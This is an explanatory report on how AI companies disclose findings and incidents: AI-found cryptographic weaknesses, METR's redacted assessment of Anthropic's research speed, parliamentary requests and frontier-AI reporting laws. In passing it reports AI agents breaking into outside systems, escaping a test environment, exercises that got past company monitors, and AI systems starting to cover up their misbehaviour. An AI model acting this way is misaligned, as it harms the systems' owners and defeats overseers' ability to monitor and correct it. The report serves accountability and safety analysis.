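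In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed their part, writing that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in recent months while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, and did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

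| | Lattice attack | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What it affects | Some post-quantum cryptography, in theory | Some cryptography in use now |
| Who heard first | Independent cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| What the public has | The full papers and an outside review | A warning, with no method or affected algorithm |
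| Advice to system owners | Keep moving to post-quantum standards | Move to post-quantum standards faster |

It isn't clear how long the government knew before it warned the public. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and one said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). If the pause followed the discovery, officials had at least a month to prepare. They could have used that time both to brief the firms that run much of the internet, at least one of which did get a briefing, and to read other countries' messages.

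### Why Anthropic published only one finding

Anthropic hasn't fully explained why it treated the findings differently, but the main reasons are fairly easy to guess. Nobody can use the lattice attack, so publishing it gave attackers almost no help, and the expected harm in the extended Hand formula was close to zero. Publishing it helped defenders quite a lot, because most organisations have not finished adopting the new standards and can still choose stronger or more varied ones. It also let outsiders look for mistakes.

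The undisclosed weaknesses could be far more useful to an attacker. If a method works against encryption that banks and hospitals use today, publishing it might let criminals attack them before they could replace that encryption. The companies have not revealed whether the weaknesses are serious enough to allow such attacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that nobody has said publicly whether they break any standard completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind it.

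Ordinary coordinated disclosure doesn't fit such a case well. Thousands of companies have built the same mathematics into their products, and a 90-day deadline would probably pass before most of them could replace it. But without a deadline, the secrecy could last until the slowest organisation has replaced it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

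The government could instead release the information in stages. It might name the affected algorithms once the largest internet companies had replaced them, and publish the method a fixed number of years later. It could also let a group like CIRG examine the weaknesses in confidence and report on how serious they are. Britain's confirmation is some evidence that the discovery is real, but as far as the public knows, no independent panel has reviewed it.

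### What the secrecy cost

Rumours began before anyone had published the findings. Nature ran a story on 26 November about a possible cryptographic breakthrough, and the Guardian reported two days later that AI companies were holding back significant findings. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, the clues included vague social media posts by employees and claims by researchers that they had seen the results. The review group then launched a website promising a statement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, notes the irony that people took the site as a sign of disaster when the cryptographers had formed the group to give calm advice.

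Knodel thinks everyone should have waited for the papers and that responsible communication sometimes means saying nothing yet. This is good advice for the lattice attack, because Anthropic published the details two weeks after sharing them. The advice is harder to follow for the undisclosed weaknesses, because nobody has announced when the public will learn more. Johnson describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with fears that RSA and elliptic curves had completely failed. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply after the December announcement.

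Official messages added to the confusion. The NSA joined the statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but its own advisory called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The two messages are compatible, although Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, took them to mean that the NSA disagreed with the rest of the government. A weakness that nobody can use this year may still be urgent if replacing the encryption takes five years. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, so a message sent today may need protection against an attack that becomes possible in 2030. Officials could have avoided much of the confusion by explaining this in a sentence or two.

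The people who run computer systems had the most practical problem, which was deciding what to upgrade first. If a hospital can afford to upgrade only half its systems this year, the right half depends on where the weakness is. If it is in the way computers agree on keys, the hospital should start with the connections that carry patient records, because someone may be recording them to decrypt later. If it is in signatures, the hospital should start with the systems that check software updates, because an attacker could forge an update. The NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several methods it had never approved for them, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. It did not say whether any of these methods had become weaker. As a stopgap, it suggested larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

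Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on the discovery and that it was "a big deal", but that he couldn't share all the details yet. Tsai quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Cloudflare could plan its upgrades knowing more than the hospital did. Critics objected to the same kind of advantage in Project Glasswing.

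System owners need fewer details about a weakness in encryption than about an ordinary software flaw. A maker can't fix a program without knowing what is wrong with it. But if the post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses, owners can solve the problem by moving to them, whichever older algorithm is affected. A vague warning can therefore be enough to act on, although it makes the work more expensive and harder to prioritize. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still told businesses to upgrade quickly.

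Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They evidently think the government's deadlines of 2030 and 2031 are too late for themselves. Others may not be able to match their speed, because the two companies have more engineers and fewer old machines than most hospitals.

### Whether companies should keep looking for weaknesses

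The NSA may soon restrict this research further. Geo News reports that the agency has considered requiring people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and requiring companies to show it significant code-breaking results first. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing the research down (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She supports holding back the details of a dangerous discovery while people assess and repair the damage, but she thinks this is different from not making the discovery. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less testing would leave them with less reason to trust it.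 She also doubts that a few companies or one country can contain mathematical discoveries. If American researchers stop, their adversaries can carry on, and defenders will learn of a weakness only when someone uses it.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but many others share her view. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the anonymous sources added that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, the pause has used up most of the time American companies had to find weaknesses first.

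The strongest argument for a pause is that finding weaknesses faster than anyone can repair them may make people less safe. Every discovery creates a secret that someone could steal, and Project Glasswing showed how quickly a model can overwhelm the people who write fixes. If only American models can currently find these weaknesses, a short pause delays when attackers have them. But the argument depends on that lead being real and on defenders using the time to upgrade. It might justify a pause of some months, but not a permanent requirement for clearances.

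Goldwasser's argument is also stronger for some targets than for others. Attacking the new standards is very useful now, because a standard is much easier to change before it is installed worldwide. Attacking RSA is less useful, since organisations already know they should replace it and a new weakness would mainly give them a reason to hurry. The lattice papers are the more useful kind of research, and the NSA's pause stops that kind too if it covers everything.

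In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser and argued that testing their models gives defenders time. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their commercial and internal models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This makes misuse harder, but it could stop independent cryptographers from using the best models to check the standards. The companies could make an exception for vetted academics, including foreign ones. Many leading cryptographers are not American, and under the NSA's proposals some might lose access to their own work.

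### What would show whether the warning helped

Replacing old cryptography can take many years. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues publicly showed that MD5, a method for making short fingerprints of files, was broken, because they could produce two different files with the same fingerprint. In 2008, researchers used the weakness to forge a certificate that browsers would trust. In 2012, after eight years of public warnings, investigators found that spies had used a similar trick to make a virus called Flame look like genuine Microsoft software.

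Some of the present change has gone faster. Cloudflare reported in late 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled already used post-quantum methods to agree on keys. Signatures and machines that are hard to update, such as medical devices and payment terminals, have moved much more slowly. Researchers can scan websites to see whether the December warning sped up the change. Scans can't reach the internal systems of hospitals and utilities, so researchers would have to ask those organizations about them.

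The other unknown is how soon somebody else finds the same weakness. Two studies from 2017, before AI models were good at finding flaws, estimated how often this happened with ordinary software. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart put the chance at about 6% within a year in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated 15% to 20% in *Taking Stock*. Weaknesses in mathematics may be rarer and harder to find, but the models are much better at finding them than people were in 2017.

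A simple calculation shows why both speeds matter. The table assumes that attackers have a 20% chance of finding a weakness each year, and that a public warning cuts the time needed to replace the encryption from five years to two or three. The warning might also double the attackers' chances by alerting them that there is something to look for.

| Invented figures | Years to replace the encryption | Attackers' chance of finding the weakness each year | Chance that they find it in time |
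|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 5 | 20% | 67% |
| Warning that doesn't help attackers | 2 | 20% | 36% |
| Warning that doubles their chances | 2 | 40% | 64% |
| The same warning, with slower replacement | 3 | 40% | 78% |

A warning that doubles the attackers' chances reduces the danger only if organisations finish within about two years and two months. This is a good reason to keep a warning vague, but also to give system owners enough information to move quickly.

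The discovery dates would help people estimate the real figures. If Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness three weeks apart, other companies with similar models will probably find it soon. If they found different weaknesses, there may be many more left to find. The two companies could let people check this later without revealing their cryptographic results now. They could publish a hash of each paper, which is a short string of characters that nobody can turn back into the document. Once the papers were public, anyone could check them against the hashes. Anthropic published hashes in April for flaws that Mythos had found and nobody had fixed.

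An outside mathematician might also publish one of the weaknesses independently. If that happened next spring, the private warning would have given defenders only a few extra months. Five years without a publication would not show that secrecy had worked, because a spy agency that found the weakness would have good reason to keep quiet.

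## Whether outsiders can rely on what companies report about themselves

Hardly anyone outside the companies and a few governments can judge how serious the undisclosed weaknesses in encryption are, and much of what AI companies report about themselves is just as hard to check. Anyone can test a released model, and a mathematician can read a proof, but outsiders can't repeat a survey of a company's staff or search its records for accidents it didn't report. In 2026 Anthropic let an outside organisation spend eleven weeks examining one such claim, about the speed of its research.

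### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team's work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

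The data Anthropic gave METR included test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". But METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed. After METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, its reviewers acknowledged that their methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. The data were probably genuine, though, because faking eleven weeks of records would require many employees, any of whom might reveal it.

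METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR thought the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

### How firm the figure is

The estimate is based mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's index of model ability. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

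The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and how to treat the difficulty of the tests. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well.

The treatment of difficulty matters because ability has no natural unit. Tests can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on how far apart the index places the tests in difficulty. Suppose three models, each released a year after the last, score 100, 115 and 144. The yearly gain has almost doubled, from 15 points to 29. An index that placed the hardest tests closer together might give the third model 132 instead. The ranking would be the same, but the yearly gain would have risen by only 13%, from 15 points to 17.

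When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. Its models now get close to full marks on many of its tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

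Asking the staff would not have settled how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. In informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October, but METR gave these estimates little weight. Someone who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day and a half may still have to wait a week for the results. If the work that AI speeds up used to take 55% of the time needed to build a better model, making that work 12 times faster would only double the overall pace.

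It is also hard to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

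AP (2026) fairly summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but METR was unsure how far the gains extend beyond well-specified tasks. A model that can solve twice as many of these tasks may be little better at deciding which experiment is worth running.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the assessment that was not already public. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

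METR published a table of information it had seen but had to redact. According to Bot Mutiny, this included important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing the information.

Readers of the public version know roughly how fast Anthropic has been going, but not much about why METR expects the pace to continue or slow down. The missing forecasts and details about bottlenecks are important to anyone deciding whether to restrict this research. If the pace has doubled, a government may have time to prepare if Anthropic will soon run short of computing power for experiments, but very little if there is no such bottleneck.

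Outsiders also can't form their own view of the hidden evidence, even though experts could reasonably disagree about it. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but he defended the redactions on the same grounds. His defence is more convincing for training methods than for forecasts. Anthropic could publish its forecasts a year late, when they would be much less useful to rivals but outsiders could still check their accuracy.

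Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR has not published enough for readers to tell. Some of the redacted material could point to a slower pace, and METR could have weighed it and still reached the same conclusion.

The information Anthropic allowed METR to publish still changed the debate. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. The internal models' scores make that argument much harder to defend. Outsiders couldn't have worked out those scores themselves, and got them because the company chose to release them.

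### Two versions of the August risk report

METR had already compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of the August risk report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

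The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Brinsa reports that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

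Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration uses the figure 2, so it matters whether readers think the company is just below 2 or far from it, even though the difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. To use invented figures, if a company's best estimate is 1.97 and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. For a company with a best estimate of 1.4 and the same uncertainty, the chance is about 2%. Both companies could truthfully write that they did not think they had reached 2, but a government would want to respond to them differently.

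This doesn't show that Anthropic lied, because its public sentence agreed with its central estimate and 1.97 came from a single indicator. The wording was also more defensible if it referred only to AI's contribution. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. But Anthropic could have explained this, or given a range such as "1.6 to 2.2", without revealing anything about its methods. A range would probably not have helped a rival more than the sentence it published.

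METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of METR's view on 5 November, about twelve weeks after the risk report came out. If AI progress had doubled in speed, those twelve weeks would have brought nearly six months of progress at the old rate.

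| Date in 2026 | Source | Account of the speed |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | The private version | Central estimate just below 2, plausibly above it |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5, cited by Mowshowitz | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Early November | Anthropic's S-1 | May "imminently meet" the threshold |
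| 5 November | METR | About twice as fast on well-specified tasks |
| 6 November | Cotra | Threshold apparently already crossed |

These statements don't all measure the same thing, and Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment. Still, someone who read only the company's own documents would have had trouble telling that it was so close to the threshold in August.

Outsiders know about the difference only because Anthropic gave METR the private version and let METR publish the figure of 1.97. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since a company that wanted to hide the gap would have redacted the figure.

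METR had found a different kind of problem in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. That report relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff to conclude that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, 6% of the total, as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could fully automate it.

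METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because people had been using Opus 4.6 for some time, nobody had reported that it could automate an important field of research, and METR's own tests supported the conclusion. So the company was probably right, even though its argument was weak. Outsiders don't have that kind of reassurance about a model like Model 2, which the public never gets to use.

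### The request from Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. He gave the company a week to hand it over or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. She gave this reason for all the redactions and did not address them individually. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. She also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off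 that the company was still assessing.

Byrne replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said this "does not preclude" showing them to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to his worry that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

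Byrne is right to distinguish publishing the assessment from showing it to MPs in private. White explained why publication could help rivals, but not why letting eleven or so MPs read it would. Anthropic already shares confidential material with outsiders. Besides METR, it works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

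But an evaluator signs a contract, whereas a parliamentary committee can usually publish what it receives. In 2018 another Commons committee forced an American businessman who was visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and then published about 250 pages of them. Anthropic may also worry that if it says yes to Britain, other parliaments will ask for the same, and some may be worse at keeping secrets.

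The two sides could probably compromise. Byrne and a technical adviser could read the assessment in a supervised room without taking copies. Or specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute could read it and tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. Either arrangement would let someone answerable to British voters check the work, and rivals would learn almost nothing.

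Anthropic's position is also awkward because of what it wants from legislators. White pointed out that Amodei had published an essay that week calling for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Legislators would need the forecasts and bottlenecks that Anthropic removed, among other facts, to decide well what the limit should be and when it should apply.

American politicians have also had trouble getting answers. On 10 August, 22 members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about the three companies its models had hacked during tests, and complained that it had not released the logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic replied, but a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar called its "unwillingness" to provide the requested information deeply concerning. The lawmakers were Democrats, who were then the House minority and could not issue a subpoena by themselves. Mowshowitz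 supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment.

### How long accidents take to come out

A company has to notice an accident before it can report it, so outsiders need three dates to judge a delay: when the accident happened, when the company found out, and when it told the people affected.

It is roughly known when one of Anthropic's three break-ins happened, when the company noticed it and when it told the public. The break-in happened in April 2026 and nobody noticed for about three months, according to the follow-up letter from Casar's office. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and made the incidents public before the end of the month. So the company took about a week to report them once it started looking, but it might have started much later if OpenAI had said nothing.

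OpenAI's record is harder to assess. In June 2026, one of its agents broke into an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay doesn't show whether OpenAI noticed the break-in late or waited to report it. Better monitoring would solve the first problem, but the second would require a deadline for warning victims.

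The attack on Hugging Face became public sooner, partly because the victim noticed it. If a company's agents break into a system and the system's owner doesn't notice, the company may be the only one that can report the break-in. A company's own reports therefore matter most when outsiders are unlikely to discover an incident themselves.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Few companies volunteer such a list, and a company that published nothing would look safer to a careless reader. But the total is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the agents ran, how many runs OpenAI checked, and how many other cases it found but did not publish.

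Most of the cases dated from May or June. The agents may have behaved better afterwards, or OpenAI may need about four months to find, investigate and publish a case, so that few from late summer had appeared by mid-October. If OpenAI added the date it discovered each case, readers could begin to tell these explanations apart.

Outsiders who rely on OpenAI's reports would still have to trust its monitoring. In August, 29 members of Congress asked the company whether its rogue models had evaded its safety controls. They cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had sometimes disconnected its monitoring systems during earlier tests, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). In a three-week exercise listed in METR's *Updates* and published on 22 October, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee tried to get past OpenAI's monitors and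 found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

A METR employee found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in a similar exercise in March. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. If a model succeeds, an honest company may publish an incomplete list without knowing it.

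### Scores that compare companies

Researchers also publish rankings that compare how open or careful companies are. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives each developer up to 100 points, one for each type of information it discloses about its main model and how people use it. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The leading American developers were mostly in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

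The index helps identify subjects that the whole industry discloses nothing about. But IBM's models are far less capable than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so it has less to hide and gives up less by disclosing enough to earn a high score. A developer can also earn many points for a public model without revealing anything about a stronger one that only its staff can use.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies on information sharing as well as subjects such as risk assessment and safety plans. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grades of the eight companies, a C+ each. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI more capable than people.

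The experts base their grades mainly on documents the companies publish and on the companies' answers to a questionnaire. They can therefore spot a missing safety plan more easily than a misleading sentence in a long report. A company can get credit for publishing a risk report whether its research is 1.4 or 1.97 times as fast as before. The experts also have to decide how much each subject matters, and the institute openly campaigns for stricter rules. The grades are best read as informed opinions on what the companies have chosen to disclose.

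### When a company can refuse

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoided some of these problems because METR saw private data and wrote its own conclusions. Under the risk assessment approach METR published on 14 October, a company may redact non-public information, but METR may tell readers about the redactions and whether any of its findings depend significantly on the missing material.

This is better than a report with undisclosed gaps, because Anthropic could not remove evidence and leave readers thinking they had seen all of it. But METR can only tell readers that the missing evidence mattered, and they still have to trust its judgement of what the evidence meant. It would help if evaluators could also say whether the hidden evidence overall pointed to a higher or lower risk than the published evidence. A company could object only if the answer revealed a trade secret, which it rarely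 would.

The terms are weaker when a company withholds information from the evaluator. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests. Halfway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. It may have had a harmless reason, since a lot of research serves both purposes and is hard to classify. But the result could also have embarrassed a company that presents itself as unusually careful. METR could tell readers that the check was dropped, but not what it would have found.

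A company can also keep evaluators out altogether, as Anthropic did when it declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute in September, according to Semafor. There may then be no report to mention the refusal. METR has published no comparable assessment of research speed at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's acceleration is unusual.

Companies will probably be most willing to let outsiders investigate them when they can accept the likely findings. Anthropic had little to fear from METR's main conclusion, because Amodei was already saying publicly that AI progress had become dangerously fast, and the assessment gave him independent support. A better test of these arrangements would be a finding that a company badly wanted to hide, such as evidence that its managers had ignored a safety team's warning.

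Evaluators also have reasons to be careful about what they write. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they are examining or depend on it for money. METR mostly meets this standard. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, though AI companies also give it access and free use of their models. It can't do this kind of work without access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One member of METR's team examining Anthropic discussed a job with the company during this period of work and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

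Some limits on evaluators' access are reasonable. METR, an outside evaluator, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed its systems in the other, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. A company doesn't need to refuse evaluators altogether, because it can reduce the risk of theft by having them work on the company's computers.

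An AI company currently decides whether to give an outside evaluator access and what the evaluator may publish. *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent the public interest, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR's review went ahead because Anthropic cooperated. The trust could make such reviews routine at Anthropic.

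When a company and an evaluator disagree about a redaction, they could borrow a practice from the courts, where a judge may read a document in private to decide whether one side can keep it secret. An expert whom both sides accept could read the full assessment and allow a redaction only if the passage would help a rival or an attacker. Evaluators could also send every leading developer the same list of questions and publish which ones each company refused to answer. Governments could press companies to answer without passing a new law, by buying AI services only from those that do.

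## What the law makes companies report

METR could examine Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that give the largest AI developers less choice about what they report. But most of these duties begin only when a company releases a model or after something has gone badly wrong.

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and a voluntary code of practice details how companies can meet them.

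| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations |
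| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Under the code, summaries of their framework and model reports where necessary |
| What they tell officials | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus ownership and contact details | That a model will pass the threshold, and serious incidents; under the code, a full model report |
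| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Models used only internally | Covered by confidential summaries, normally every three months | Covered in the same way | Disputed |
| What they may redact | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details in published documents, with an explanation | The same | Sensitive details in public summaries; almost nothing in model reports to the AI Office |
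| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. Whenever it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all of this. If the law had applied in 2025, Google probably couldn't have released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results.

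California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The speed of AI research isn't part of the definition, so Anthropic could double its pace without having to tell California, unless it concluded that this made one of these disasters more likely.

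Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal assessments and allowed fines of up to $10 million.

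Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which are limited to four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- One of the catastrophic risks actually causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

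Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report before anybody has been harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Most of the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models probably didn't have to be reported either, although the law was in force. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the case most open to argument, because the models escaped a test environment. Determining whether they also deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires would take records that OpenAI holds.

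The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the state's legislature or the federal government, but the reports are exempt from public records requests.

SB 53 has a better rule on redaction than the one Anthropic followed with METR's assessment. A company that removes something from a document it has to publish must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. This is close to Byrne's request that each redaction be explained. But the rule doesn't cover METR's assessment, because nothing required Anthropic to publish it.

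The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban would be hard to apply to Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, because the statement matched the company's own estimate. A court would also have to decide whether a statement about research speed counts as a statement about catastrophic risk.

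### New York

Most of *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), which rewrote the RAISE Act, repeats California's law word for word, including the definition of an incident. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), which contains the reporting duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay its report by leaving an investigation unfinished. California's period begins when the company "discovers" an incident, and it is less clear when that happens.

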